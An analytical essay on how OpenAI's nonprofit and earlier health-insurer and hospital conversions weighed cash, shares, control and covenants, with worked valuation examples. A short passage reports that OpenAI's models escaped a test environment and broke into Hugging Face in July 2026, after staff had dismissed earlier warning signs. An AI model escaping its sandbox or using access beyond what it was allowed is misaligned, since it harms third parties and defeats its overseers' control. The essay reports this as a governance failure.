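If the company thrives, the charity that waits ends up with 794 more than the one that sold a tenth each year, but it has given up 250 of earlier spending. Waiting is better if each unit of money spent in year 15 does at least a third as much good as a unit spent earlier. Allowing for the chance that the company fails, which this calculation ignores, raises that threshold.

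Wiblin argues that money that arrives late will be worth far less, because the important decisions about AGI will already have been made. This seems right for the part of OpenAI's mission that concerns making AGI safe. It seems less right for the part that concerns spreading the benefits, because people will still be ill or poor after AGI arrives, and a foundation worth trillions could do a great deal for them. A steward whose mission is only safety has much less reason to wait for money.

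Defenders of slow giving also say that nobody can give away billions well at short notice. Wiblin agreed with much of this, saying that foundations working on AI struggled to give away more than the low billions, even over years, and that a field like AI governance can only grow so fast. Coefficient Giving, a large grant maker that has worked on AI safety for years, directed a little over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, by its own count.

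But this is a reason to spend slowly, which a foundation can do without holding one company's shares. It can sell now and keep the money in a broad mix of investments until it finds good projects. To justify keeping the shares, its board has to believe OpenAI will outgrow those other investments by enough to make up for the extra risk.

### Why some would not sell at any price

Chan Loui argued that OpenAI's nonprofit was unusual because its importance came from sitting inside a company that was building AGI and having the power to direct the work, rather than from the grants it made. Once outside, she said, it would become like a typical corporate foundation and lose its "inside track".

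Wiblin guessed that control gave the board something like a 20 percent chance of hiring its own staff, insisting on being present for discussions and directing the major decisions about how AGI arrives. He doubted that even hundreds of billions of dollars in grants would buy as much influence. Some important work happens inside companies and governments, where grants to nonprofits can't reach.

The most prominent statement of this view came in April 2025, when the group Not for Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The signers included ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. In the open letter, they argue as follows:

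- OpenAI's mission is its legal purpose, and building AGI is only a means to it. Greg Brockman had said as much in 2019.
- The organization that builds AGI is in the best position to make it safe. OpenAI's own charter accepts this, and adds that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".
- The nonprofit already controls such an organization. In principle it could use money to gain influence over AGI, but in practice it could no longer buy as much as it has.
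- A charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them. So the question is whether selling control advances that purpose, and a fair price doesn't answer it.

OpenAI planned to shift the nonprofit to general charitable work. The signers asked readers to imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project and sold that control to a company in 1943 to pursue other good causes.

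They also pointed to the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Only someone in control can keep that promise, because a grant maker has no competing project to stop.

The analogy is effective, but "no price" is too strong if taken literally. Wiblin himself guessed that the board had an 80 percent chance of never using its control to much effect. If the chance of using it were 1 percent, a large enough sum would surely be the better choice. The signers have a stronger argument that nobody was offering such a sum. They pointed out that OpenAI's plan put no dollar value on control and only exchanged the nonprofit's existing claim on profits for shares.

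#### Control in name only

Opponents of this view reply that the nonprofit had already lost most of the control it was refusing to sell. Chan Loui made this case herself. She thought the nonprofit was no match for investors with billions at stake. If they refused to invest more until the nonprofit's control ended, OpenAI would run out of funds or lose to Google or Anthropic, and the nonprofit would control a company that no longer mattered. She told Transformer that there was "just too much third-party for-profit investment to sustain this model", and that perhaps the best the nonprofit could hope for was to "take the money and run".

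OpenAI (2025) made its own version of the argument in a May letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, writing that it had changed its structure to pursue its mission while facing intense competition from companies "focused on private gain".

Wiblin wondered whether the threat was real, since another investor, perhaps SoftBank, might have accepted the capped return. The nonprofit could also have sold 1 percent of the company, raising about $1.5 billion at the 2024 valuation, and hired enough staff to argue its case. He suspected that the company and its investors did not want the nonprofit to have its own experts and opinions.

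The open letter's signers raised a related objection that has held up well. They wrote that investors had complained about the unfamiliar profit caps, but that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its finances meant removing the nonprofit from control. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the caps but left the nonprofit with the power to appoint the company's directors, and investors accepted that degree of nonprofit control.

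It is harder to say how much control the nonprofit kept. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, Not for Private Gain (2025) warned that ordinary voting control of a public benefit corporation would be much weaker than what the nonprofit had. The nonprofit had managed the old company directly, under an operating agreement that put the mission ahead of profit, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the mission against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit could dismiss a director who chose profit, but the replacement would owe the same duties and might make the same choice. Shareholders can sue to enforce the mission, but Not for Private Gain found no reported case of this in the decade or so since Delaware passed the law.

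The final terms fixed this for safety and security matters. For other decisions, such as lobbying, the weighing remains.

Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) gives a second reason for doubt, which is that the two boards overlap. If the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the group wrote, the power to hire and fire the company's directors would be "effectively meaningless". That power would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

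Testimony in the Musk trial gives some evidence of how the veto works in practice. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had held up other releases. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain, a group that reviewed the incident, notes that OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the test weeks earlier and advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier problems. The group also found no sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help the committee, whose members all serve part-time.

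So the veto has a real effect when a release comes up for review. It is less clear that a few part-time directors can control what happens inside the company between releases, which is where the July failure began.

### Cash together with voting shares

If the nonprofit had to give up control, Chan Loui wanted it to receive both cash, to pay for work in the present, and shares, to keep an interest in what she called the "future potential immense value". She wanted some of the shares to carry votes, so that the nonprofit would "still be in the room" and could speak up for the original purpose even without control. Wiblin agreed that the nonprofit should put some value on being able to watch what the company did.

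She saw that the shares might one day embarrass the nonprofit. If the company became so profit-driven that the nonprofit wanted no part of it, the nonprofit would face the question students ask universities about their investments, whether it should still hold them. It might then have to divest from what she called its own baby.

Under OpenAI's final terms, a minority of the votes helps the Foundation protect the directors it appoints from dismissal. Other shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Because the Foundation has 26 percent of the shares, they would need about 90 percent of the remaining votes to win without its support. If the Foundation sold enough stock to cover its $25 billion commitment and its stake fell to 21 percent, they would need about 84 percent. If it sold everything, they would need only two-thirds.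 The Foundation would still appoint the directors, but selling shares for cash would make them somewhat easier to remove.

### Where the camps part

Part of the disagreement is about when advanced AI will arrive. Wiblin mentioned that people who think AI much smarter than humans could arrive by 2028 would want the nonprofit to spend almost everything at once. He preferred to prepare for several possibilities, so he suggested spending 10 percent a year. OpenAI's board appears to agree that early money matters, since Taylor advertised the deal as "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation's small grants in 2025 would make more sense if AGI were much further away.

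The camps also disagree about the risk of relying on a single holding. By September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion. If the shares lost half their value, the Foundation would lose about $100 billion, four times what it has promised to spend on disease and AI resilience. The coalition sees that as a gamble with public money. Taylor's side sees the link to OpenAI's fortunes as the reason to hold shares. Which side is right depends partly on whether the mission needs more money when OpenAI does well or when it does badly.

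Cash has a clear advantage for a steward that keeps a veto, because owning shares could affect how it uses that veto. *Not for Private Gain* raises the concern that the tenfold target in the Foundation's warrant rewards speed when the public might need caution. Altman has said that the mission comes first, and told Vanity Fair that if the share price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). But Altman holds no OpenAI shares, while almost all of the Foundation's wealth is in them.

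Unlike cash in the bank, a veto works only if others keep their promises. OpenAI may list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation's special stock and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. People who favor a veto think that contracts and attentive attorneys general can hold a company to its word for decades, while those who prefer cash doubt it.

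Finally, valuation experts couldn't tell Transformer in 2024 whether OpenAI's nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. The coalition has asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation before OpenAI lists, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group. Chan Loui thought that a court that found the payment unfair would order a larger one and leave the new structure alone. If she is right, a nonprofit that sells control too cheaply has some chance of getting more money later but probably won't get control back.

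Shares reduce the problem of setting the right price but don't remove it. If OpenAI turns out to be worth ten times what appraisers thought, a 26 percent stake is worth ten times as much too, while a cash payment stays the same. But nobody can tell from a rising share price whether 26 percent was the right fraction. To judge that, someone has to work out what the nonprofit's old rights were worth.

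## Insurer conversions and the problem of price

American regulators were pricing large charities long before OpenAI restructured, and much of their practice comes from health insurance. Doctors and hospitals founded the Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans in the 1930s as nonprofit insurers, each covering a state or part of one. At first the plans accepted anyone who applied and in return paid little or no tax. By the 1980s they were losing customers to commercial insurers that could raise money by selling stock, and many wanted to sell stock too. Managed Care's *Health plan foundations how well are they spending money* counts about 30 foundations formed through health plan conversions between 1984 and 2006.

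These conversions are a good test of cash against shares because similar businesses were paid for in different ways, and a later stock price or takeover often showed what a company had been worth. Price mattered more here than it would for a steward of a risky technology, because a foundation with enough money can keep paying for health care without running an insurer.

### Early sales at low prices

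Health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which provide care through a fixed network of doctors for a set fee, converted first. A 1996 article in The American Prospect gave figures for several of them. Its author was a co-director of Consumers Union's West Coast office, which had campaigned on these deals for 12 years.

| Health plan | Value at conversion | Later market value | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
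| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 (1984) | $20 million (1986) | 200 times |
| PacifiCare | $360,000 (1984) | $45 million (within a year) | 125 times |
| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million (1985) | $40 million (1986) | 10 times |
| Family Health Plan | $38 million | $135 million (two years later) | 3.6 times |

The charity got roughly the first figure, and the new owners kept the difference. A campaigner chose these examples, and the later values include growth and any money investors added after the conversion. Growth might explain most of the rise at Family Health Plan, but it can't explain the rise at PacifiCare, which would have had to grow 125-fold in less than a year.

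The article attributes the low prices to how the insurers were valued. Some regulators counted only tangible property, although an HMO's most valuable assets are usually its name, its contracts with doctors and its list of members. Few regulators asked for competing bids. The executives who ran the nonprofit also tended to buy shares in the new company at the low price, so they had no reason to argue for a higher one.

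Nobody appraised Nevada's Blue Cross plan before it merged into Colorado's at the end of 1996. The public learned of the deal two weeks later, on the day the merged company applied to become for-profit. Nevada got $1.5 million for a children's health foundation, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets of Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2004), a state-by-state record by a consumer group. That came to less than $40 for each of the plan's 40,000 subscribers. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* calls it a tiny fraction of the plan's charitable value, which is probably right but hard to prove without an appraisal. The Nevada plan also owed the Colorado plan $9.8 million, a debt that the merger canceled.

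Virginia's Blue Cross plan, Trigon, paid the state $175 million when it converted in 1996, again with no independent valuation. Six years later Anthem, an Indiana insurer, bought Trigon for $3.5 billion. The public had no clear claim to that whole sum, because Trigon had been a mutual company, owned by its policyholders, and they received some stock in the new company. But since Trigon had paid the state in cash, the public received no share of the sale price, whatever share it was due.

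### Health Net takes a note and shares

Health Net, a California HMO with nearly 900,000 members, announced in 1991 that it wanted to convert and valued itself at $104 million. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated HMOs, rejected the figure, and four competitors started bidding. Health Net turned them all down but had to raise its own offer to $300 million plus 80 percent of the new company's shares. The money and shares went to a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation. The $300 million was payable over 15 years, so it worked much like a promissory note.

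By 1996 the foundation's assets were worth $800 million to $900 million, more than eight times Health Net's first figure. Most of the difference came from the foundation's shares. Thirty-three executives had bought the other 20 percent of the company for $1.5 million, and at that price the foundation's 80 percent was worth only $6 million. If the foundation had taken that amount in cash instead of shares, it would have ended up with about $306 million.

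The executives' 20 percent was worth about $315 million by April 1996. Their gain is the amount the foundation lost by receiving 80 percent of the company instead of all of it.

### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California was nearly ten times as large as Health Net. It ran a $55 million deficit in 1986 and came close to insolvency, but by 1991 it was earning $160 million a year under its chief executive, Leonard Schaeffer. It wanted to raise money on the stock market without losing the Blue Cross name. The national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which licenses the name, did not then let a for-profit company be the main holder of a license.

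Blue Cross decided to move most of its business into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sell about a fifth of it to the public. The nonprofit parent would keep the other 80 percent and 97.5 percent of the votes, according to a company history, *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. California law required a nonprofit that converted to give its full value to charity, but Blue Cross argued that it was not converting, since only its subsidiary was for-profit. The Department of Corporations approved the plan without asking for any payment, and the share sale in early 1993 raised $517 million.

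#### From $100 million to everything

State legislators objected, and in August 1993 Blue Cross agreed to settle. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Agrees to Pay $100 Million to Charity* gives the terms as $5 million a year for 20 years. Discounted at 7 percent, those payments were worth about $53 million at the time. The WellPoint shares that Blue Cross still held were worth about $2.2 billion.

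That same month a new commissioner, Gary Mendoza, took over the Department of Corporations. He told Blue Cross that the settlement was inadequate, and in the spring of 1994 he asked for at least $100 million that year and 40 percent of its WellPoint stock. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Offers Part of WellPoint* (1994), Blue Cross countered with 12 million shares, worth $363 million, and an extra $25 million in cash. It maintained that no law required it to hand over stock.

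The national association then changed its rules to let for-profit companies hold the license, so Blue Cross no longer needed a nonprofit parent to keep its name. In September 1994 it offered to give a foundation everything it had, mainly 80 million WellPoint shares worth $2.2 billion. Mendoza's persistence therefore only partly explains the offer. Governing also credits some political blunders, such as insulting a leading legislator and annoying the governor.

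#### Stock price or auction

Blue Cross wanted to value WellPoint at its stock price of a little over $27 a share, or about $2.7 billion for the whole company. Mendoza insisted on testing that figure by inviting bids. In March 1995 Blue Shield of California, a competitor, offered $4.5 billion and then $4.8 billion, about 75 percent more than the market value.

WellPoint refused and announced a merger with Health Systems International, the company that Health Net had become. A spokesperson for the California Medical Association said WellPoint's managers had feared losing their jobs in a takeover. The merger collapsed later that year.

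Blue Shield's bid shows how much more a buyer would pay for all of WellPoint than investors would pay for a few shares. It doesn't show that the stock market had undervalued WellPoint, because Blue Shield would have gained a large HMO business and removed a rival. At $4.8 billion, Blue Cross's 80 percent would have brought in about $3.8 billion.

#### The final terms

The deal closed in May 1996. According to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger*, WellPoint shareholders received $10 in cash and two-thirds of a new share for each old share. Blue Cross therefore received $800 million and about 53 million new shares for its 80 million shares. WellPoint also paid for the Blue Cross name and the parent's remaining business. Estimates of the total range from $3 billion to $3.3 billion, at least 30 times the 1993 settlement.

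Two foundations shared the proceeds. According to Sullivan in *Foundation*, the California Endowment started with $900 million and the California HealthCare Foundation with $2.1 billion, but the HealthCare Foundation's money was all in WellPoint stock. As it sold the stock, it had to pass 80 percent of the proceeds to the Endowment.

Tax law probably explains this arrangement. The Endowment is a private foundation, so it is subject to the 20 percent limit on voting stock. The HealthCare Foundation is a social welfare organization under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, so the limit does not apply to it, but the state still held it to the 5 percent payout rule.

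Mendoza had also worried about who would run the foundations. Blue Cross first proposed that its own 19 directors run them, with Schaeffer as chair. Independent members ended up with a majority at the Endowment, but former Blue Cross directors had a majority at the HealthCare Foundation, which held the stock.

### Ownership without votes

The California HealthCare Foundation owned 80 percent of WellPoint but could not use all its votes. The national association licensed the Blue Cross name on the condition that WellPoint stay independent of any large shareholder, including a charity. The *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) therefore required the foundation to place enough shares with a bank, Wilmington Trust, to keep its remaining votes at or below 50 percent until May 1999 and 20 percent until May 2001. After that the foundation could vote only a small holding, which the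 company history puts at under 5 percent.

The bank had to vote these shares for the directors WellPoint's board nominated, and against removing a director unless the board agreed or there was serious misconduct. On most other matters it had to copy the other shareholders' votes. The foundation kept the dividends and could sell at any time. In June 1996, according to Wilmington Trust's *Schedule 13G* (1996), the bank held 30.4 percent of the company, which left the foundation with just under half the votes.

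The foundation gave up most of its control over five years, and the terms show no separate payment for it. It sold its shares in blocks to ordinary investors, who had no reason to pay extra for the right to run WellPoint. The table tracks those sales, using the foundation's accounts, the trust agreement and the Los Angeles Times' *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock*.

| Period | Shares sold | Approximate price | Shares left |
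|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | None | $39 | 53 million (80%) |
| To June 1997 | 23 million | Not published | 30 million (43%) |
| April 1998 | 7 million | $67 | 23 million (33%) |
| May 1998 to February 1999 | 5 million | Not published | 18 million |
| March 1999 to February 2000 | 13.5 million | $79 | 4.4 million |
| March 2000 to February 2001 | 4.4 million | $100 | None |

The California HealthCare Foundation passed a net $2.5 billion to the Endowment, according to *Health Care in California*, its report for 1999 to 2001. If that was 80 percent of the proceeds, the stock, valued at $2.1 billion at the conversion, brought in about $3.1 billion. WellPoint's lawyer, Tom Gaiser, told *Governing* that "the charitable interests were the beneficiaries of our good performance."

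He has a point, because this gain did not come from correcting a low appraisal. Investors had been trading WellPoint's shares for three years before the conversion, so the 1996 price was a fair guide to their value without control. The foundation earned more because it took the risk of holding the shares. American stocks roughly doubled between 1996 and 2000, so a foundation with cash could also have done well by investing it. WellPoint's shares later reached $120, while those of Health Net, its former merger partner, stood at about $21, according to an article that Consumer Watchdog carried.

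Cash and stock together brought the two foundations about $4 billion, much of it years after the conversion. Blue Shield's bid would have produced about $3.8 billion in 1995, if Blue Shield could have raised the money and regulators had let two such large competitors merge. The charity might have done as well, or better, by selling control to the highest bidder.

### Missouri's foundation and a takeover

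Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri copied California's original plan. In 1994 it moved about 80 percent of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, RightChoice, with the regulator's approval and no payment to charity. The state changed its mind, and in 1996 a court ruled that the nonprofit had exceeded its authority. The two sides then agreed that a new foundation would receive all 15 million of the nonprofit's RightChoice shares, an 80 percent stake.

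During the hearings on that settlement, the Blue Cross plan in Kansas City offered to buy the Missouri plan for $278 million. The state stayed with the share arrangement, and the shares were worth about $400 million when the Missouri Foundation for Health received them in November 2000. A year later WellPoint agreed to buy RightChoice for $66 a share, and the foundation's value rose to about $880 million, more than three times the Kansas City offer.

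Missouri's foundation still held most of its stock when a buyer bid for the whole company, so it received the takeover price. California's foundation sold its stock to the market in stages and never received a takeover price. A 1998 settlement promised Georgia's foundation $70 million to $80 million, but the foundation received $124 million after WellPoint raised its offer for the Georgia plan.

By about 2008 the four largest foundations created by health plan conversions were the California Endowment ($3.5 billion), Missouri's ($1.2 billion), the California Wellness Foundation ($1.1 billion) and the California HealthCare Foundation ($850 million). All four got most of their wealth from shares. But they also came from large insurers, so the ranking alone doesn't prove that shares were the better payment.

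### Protecting a cash price

A seller who wants cash can hold an auction, as Colorado's Blue Cross plan more or less did in 1999. Anthem first promised a foundation $100 million, then raised its offer to $155 million after other insurers showed interest. Jack Ehnes, a former state insurance commissioner, told Governing that bidding probably measures a company's value better than hearings or a theoretical audit.

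But the auction was unfair because the plan had borrowed from Anthem on terms that penalized it for choosing another buyer. It would owe $6 million for leaving, plus half of anything another bidder paid above Anthem's price. WellPoint offered $266 million for the company, $111 million more than Anthem, so accepting would have cost the plan about $61 million. WellPoint withdrew when the plan would not say whether it would enforce those terms.

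Maryland relied on its regulator instead. In January 2002 CareFirst, the nonprofit parent of the Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., applied to convert and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion. That year Maryland's legislature passed new rules that required the buyer to pay the foundation in cash and CareFirst to prove that the deal was in the public interest.

The insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, hired the Blackstone Group to check the price. *Sustaining the Charitable Mission of Horizon Blue Cross Blue Shield after Conversion* (Tiedemann, Cantor and colleagues, 2003) reports that Blackstone used four methods and got values from $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion. It describes the usual methods as comparing the company with similar ones, adding up the cost of replacing its assets, or discounting its estimated future cash flow to the present. None covers everything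 an insurer owns. Discounted cash flow, for example, can miss the value of a famous name.

Larsen rejected the sale in March 2003. He found that CareFirst's board had failed to get an adequate price, neglected its nonprofit mission and ignored the effect on the community. The executives would have received about $75 million in bonuses and severance from the sale.

By Blackstone's valuation, the price was between $50 million and $950 million too low. Maryland's rule required payment in cash, so the foundation could never have recovered that shortfall if the appraisal turned out to be wrong. The rule spared the foundation the risk of a falling share price and years of voting limits, but left it entirely dependent on a commissioner being willing to reject a low price.

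A fair price would not always have protected customers. In 2002 the Kansas insurance commissioner, Kathleen Sebelius, rejected Anthem's purchase of the state's Blue Cross plan after consultants estimated that premiums could rise by $248 million over five years. Anthem had offered $25 million to hold premiums down. Customers would have paid the increase, so no appraisal of the company would have included it as a cost. The state's supreme court upheld Sebelius's decision.

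### All the stock, but not the control of it

North Carolina came closest to removing the problem of price. A 1998 law required any Blue Cross conversion to give a foundation the company's full value. When the plan applied to convert in 2002, the foundation was to receive all the company's stock, so the state did not need to decide what the company was worth. Premera, the Blue Cross plan in Washington and Alaska, proposed a stock payment the same year but did not explain how it would value the stock.

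The North Carolina plan still failed, this time over control. The company and the national association insisted that the company keep ultimate control of the foundation's stock. State officials and consumer groups objected, and the company withdrew its application in July 2003.

The objection is also partly about price. Shares protect a charity from a low appraisal only if the charity can choose when to sell them. If the company can force an early sale, the charity may have to accept the low price it was trying to avoid.

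### What a low appraisal costs

Suppose a charity owns all of a company that is really worth 100, and an appraiser values it at 40. The table shows what the charity ends up with under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the charity ends up with | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer pays cash for the whole company | 40 | 60 |
| A buyer pays with 40 of its own shares | About 45 | About 55 |
| The charity keeps its shares, and investors put in 40 for new ones | 70 | 30 |
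| The charity keeps all the shares, and nobody else buys in | 100 | 0 |

In the second row, the buyer is worth 400 before the deal and issues 40 in new shares, so the charity holds one-eleventh of a combined company that is really worth 500. The charity recovers a little of its loss because it owns a small part of the buyer that underpaid it. WellPoint stock would likewise have done little to correct the price of CareFirst, because the protection comes from holding shares in the company that the appraiser misvalued.

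In the third row, investors who put in 40 get half the company, because the appraiser thinks the old business is also worth 40. The company is now really worth 140, so the charity's half is worth 70.

The same rule covers a cash sale, a sale of new shares and no sale at all. The charity loses the appraisal error multiplied by the fraction of the company sold at the low price. If V is the true value, A the appraised value and s the fraction sold, then

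loss = s × (V − A).

Underpricing the company by 60 costs the charity the full 60 if it sells the whole company for cash (s = 1) and nothing if it sells no shares (s = 0). WellPoint sold about a fifth of its shares in 1993, so the same error would have cost Blue Cross only about 12.

A charity that takes cash can also gain from an appraisal error. If the appraiser values the company at 160 and it is worth 100, the charity gains 60. A steward that expected overvaluation and undervaluation to be equally likely could reasonably accept cash. But the errors in the early insurer conversions were mostly undervaluations, because the people proposing the price were often going to own the company.

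This protection depends on the charity starting with a known share of the company. Blue Cross of California and Blue Cross of Missouri each handed over its entire 80 percent stake in a subsidiary, so nobody had to negotiate a fraction. If a charity's fair share is 50 percent and it accepts 40, it loses 10 when the company is worth 100, but 100 when the company is worth 1,000. An error in a cash price stays the same size however well the company does.

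A low appraisal can also understate the fraction of the company that belongs to the charity. Suppose other people have a right to the first 30 of the company's value and the charity gets the rest. At the true value of 100, the charity's claim is worth 70. At an appraised value of 40, the claim appears to be worth 10, a quarter of the company. If the charity takes cash, it receives 10 and loses 60. If it takes a quarter of the shares, it receives 25 in true value and still loses 45.

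OpenAI's nonprofit had a claim of this type because investors and staff would be paid first, so its 26 percent was exposed to both errors. Selling a small part of the company on the market would have helped less than it did for WellPoint, because the price would not have determined what fraction of the company the nonprofit should get.

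## Hospital sales and the promises attached to them

When a nonprofit insurer turns commercial, its customers can often buy a policy elsewhere. People in a town with one hospital have no local alternative, and even a foundation with a large endowment can't easily open a second one. So charities that sell hospitals usually take cash and also make the buyer promise to run them in certain ways. These promises work much like a veto over particular decisions, such as closing the emergency room.

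### How such a deal is built

When a charity sells a hospital, it uses the money to settle its debts, and whatever remains goes into a conversion foundation. The sale contract also binds the buyer to covenants, which are promises about its future conduct. Typically the buyer agrees to keep listed services open, to spend a set sum on buildings and equipment, and to keep treating poor patients free or at low cost. Most covenants have an expiry date. An outside firm, called the monitor, may check each year whether the buyer is complying. If the buyer breaks a covenant, the foundation or the state's attorney general can go to court.

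Covenants cost the charity money, even though the contract puts no price on them. Suppose a maternity ward loses 2 a year and the buyer must keep it open for ten years. The buyer expects to lose about 20, so it will offer up to 20 less for the hospital. The charity in effect pays for the promise by accepting a lower price, and it gets very little for that money if nobody can enforce the promise.

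### Mission Health

Mission Health was a nonprofit system of six hospitals in western North Carolina, the largest in Asheville. On August 30, 2018, it agreed to sell to HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital company in the United States, for $1.5 billion. The sale closed at the end of January 2019, and the proceeds went to a new charity, Dogwood Health Trust.

State law gave the attorney general, Josh Stein, a chance to object. His office hired its own valuation firm, which agreed with the seller's adviser that the price was fair, and then negotiated over the covenants. The North Carolina Department of Justice (2019) listed the results in its letter of non-objection:

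- HCA would provide listed services at the five smaller hospitals for ten years instead of five.
- An independent monitor would review HCA's compliance, and HCA would need its consent to use certain exceptions.
- The attorney general could enforce the main promises himself, in the state's Business Court and not in private arbitration.
- HCA would keep an improved charity care policy for ten years and build a 120-bed psychiatric hospital.
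- Dogwood's board could not include HCA employees or sitting members of Mission's board.

The promise about the Asheville hospital already had a ten-year term, and Stein's office did not change its wording. HCA "shall not discontinue the provision of" a list of services there, including emergency, trauma and cancer care, unless an advisory board consents. After ten years, HCA can drop a service if the hospital no longer has the qualified staff to provide it.

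#### Three words in the contract

The contract doesn't define "shall not discontinue". The N.C. Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) quotes emails that show how that happened. Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, told HCA during the negotiations that his board cared about two things, the size of the foundation and keeping the hospital's current services for at least ten years. He wanted the contract to describe those services in general terms. HCA wanted a literal list, and Paulus gave way, writing that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal".

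Stein's staff noticed the gap during the review. Jennifer Harrod, the lawyer who signed the non-objection letter, wrote to colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to maintain services at current levels. She added that the contract contained no such commitment and that HCA said it would never have agreed to one. The state let the sale go ahead with the clause unchanged.

The disagreement surfaced when care got worse. A group of cancer doctors left the hospital, and Mission's own oncologists went from seeing 128 new cancer patients in December 2022 to 10 in December 2023. Nurses testified that one new emergency area could have 30 patients for each nurse. Federal inspectors found in 2023 that conditions had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", their most serious finding. Stein sued on December 14, 2023, and asked the court to order HCA to restore emergency and cancer care to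 pre-sale levels.

HCA's lawyers replied that the contract is "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required" (Jones, *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*). They argue that HCA breaks its promise only if it eliminates a service completely. The state says that HCA must provide at least as much as Mission did before the sale, and that a service has in effect ended if it is so poor that patients can't use it.

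Judge Julianna Earp ruled in July 2026 that both readings are reasonable and that a trial must settle which one the parties intended. In an important win for the state, she rejected HCA's argument that it only had to supply the building, staff and equipment in case doctors chose to use them, and held that it must actually make the services available. She also threw out the state's claim about ear, nose and throat surgery because the state had identified no evidence for it.

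The lawsuit has no final outcome yet. By late July the court had not announced a trial date, and Earp was about to retire and hand the case to another judge. In October, North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority to enforce purchase* (2026) reported that HCA was now challenging the state's authority to enforce the agreement at all. That authority was one of the main things Stein had negotiated for in 2019.

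#### What the monitors could do

Dogwood hires the monitor. WUNC's *New independent monitor finds HCA in potential noncompliance at Mission* (2024) reports that the first, Gibbins Advisors, found HCA in compliance four years in a row. HCA then cited those findings in its defense. A new firm, Affiliated Monitors, took over in April 2024 and has found potential breaches in every year it has reviewed, starting with 2023, the year at issue in the state's lawsuit. Either the hospital deteriorated quickly or the first monitor interpreted the promises more leniently than the second. A steward drafting such a contract can't rely on getting the stricter monitor.

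The monitor also depends on the company for information. Clifford (2026) reports that Mission withheld some records as privileged or proprietary and declined to produce others, although HCA said it had handed over everything requested. Affiliated could still count patients, and it found that a rehabilitation program for injured workers, one of the protected services, had treated nobody after April 1, 2025. According to 828newsNOW, HCA says it has not discontinued the program, since the program could restart if employers signed new contracts.

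A finding by the monitor starts a slow procedure. Dogwood evaluates the finding, the attorney general has 30 days to respond, Dogwood notifies HCA, and the two sides talk before anyone goes to court. If Dogwood does nothing, the attorney general must give it 40 days' notice before suing on its behalf. Local governments can't intervene, and in 2024 the Business Court refused to let Buncombe County, where the hospital is, join the state's suit.

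Talks have sometimes worked. HCA extended its commitment to surgery at one of the smaller hospitals after discussions with Dogwood and the state. The monitor also dropped its concerns about charity care after HCA changed its practices and joined a state program to relieve medical debt. These concessions were fairly cheap compared with restoring a cancer department, which HCA has spent years fighting in court.

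The remedy encourages companies to break these promises. Dogwood's lawyer, Rachel Ryan, told Carolina Public Press that the only remedy under the agreement is specific performance, meaning an order to do what the contract says, with "no monetary penalties or anything like that". Suppose a company saves 10 a year by cutting a service at the start of the fifth year of a ten-year promise, and a court orders it to restore the service at the start of the tenth. The company has saved 50 and must spend 10 before the promise loosens, so it gains 40, before legal fees and damage to its reputation. The Mission dispute could follow a similar course, since the state's claims concern 2023 and the ten years end in January 2029.

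The sale went much better financially. Dogwood had about $2 billion in assets in 2024, according to Grantable's *Dogwood Health Trust*, a summary of its tax filings. It gave away more than $147 million that year. The non-objection letter lets Dogwood fund health services that HCA drops. This is a sensible safeguard for patients, but Dogwood could end up paying for care that HCA had promised Dogwood it would protect.

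### Caritas Christi

Caritas Christi, a Catholic system of six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts, was in a weaker position when it sold in 2010. It had heavy debts and an underfunded pension plan. The buyer was Cerberus Capital Management, a private equity firm, which set up a company called Steward Health Care to run the hospitals. ("Steward" here is only the company's name.)

The deal was worth $895 million on paper. About $495 million went to debts and pension obligations, and the other $400 million was a promise to invest in the hospitals over four years. The deal created no large foundation, so the patients' interest in the old charity depended almost entirely on covenants.

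The attorney general, Martha Coakley, approved the sale on conditions. Steward Health Care could not close a hospital for five years, although after three years it could close one that kept losing money. Steward had to maintain charity care and pay for five years of monitoring by her office. It could also give up the hospitals' Catholic identity if it paid $25 million to charity, whereas the Mission contract set no price for breaking a promise.

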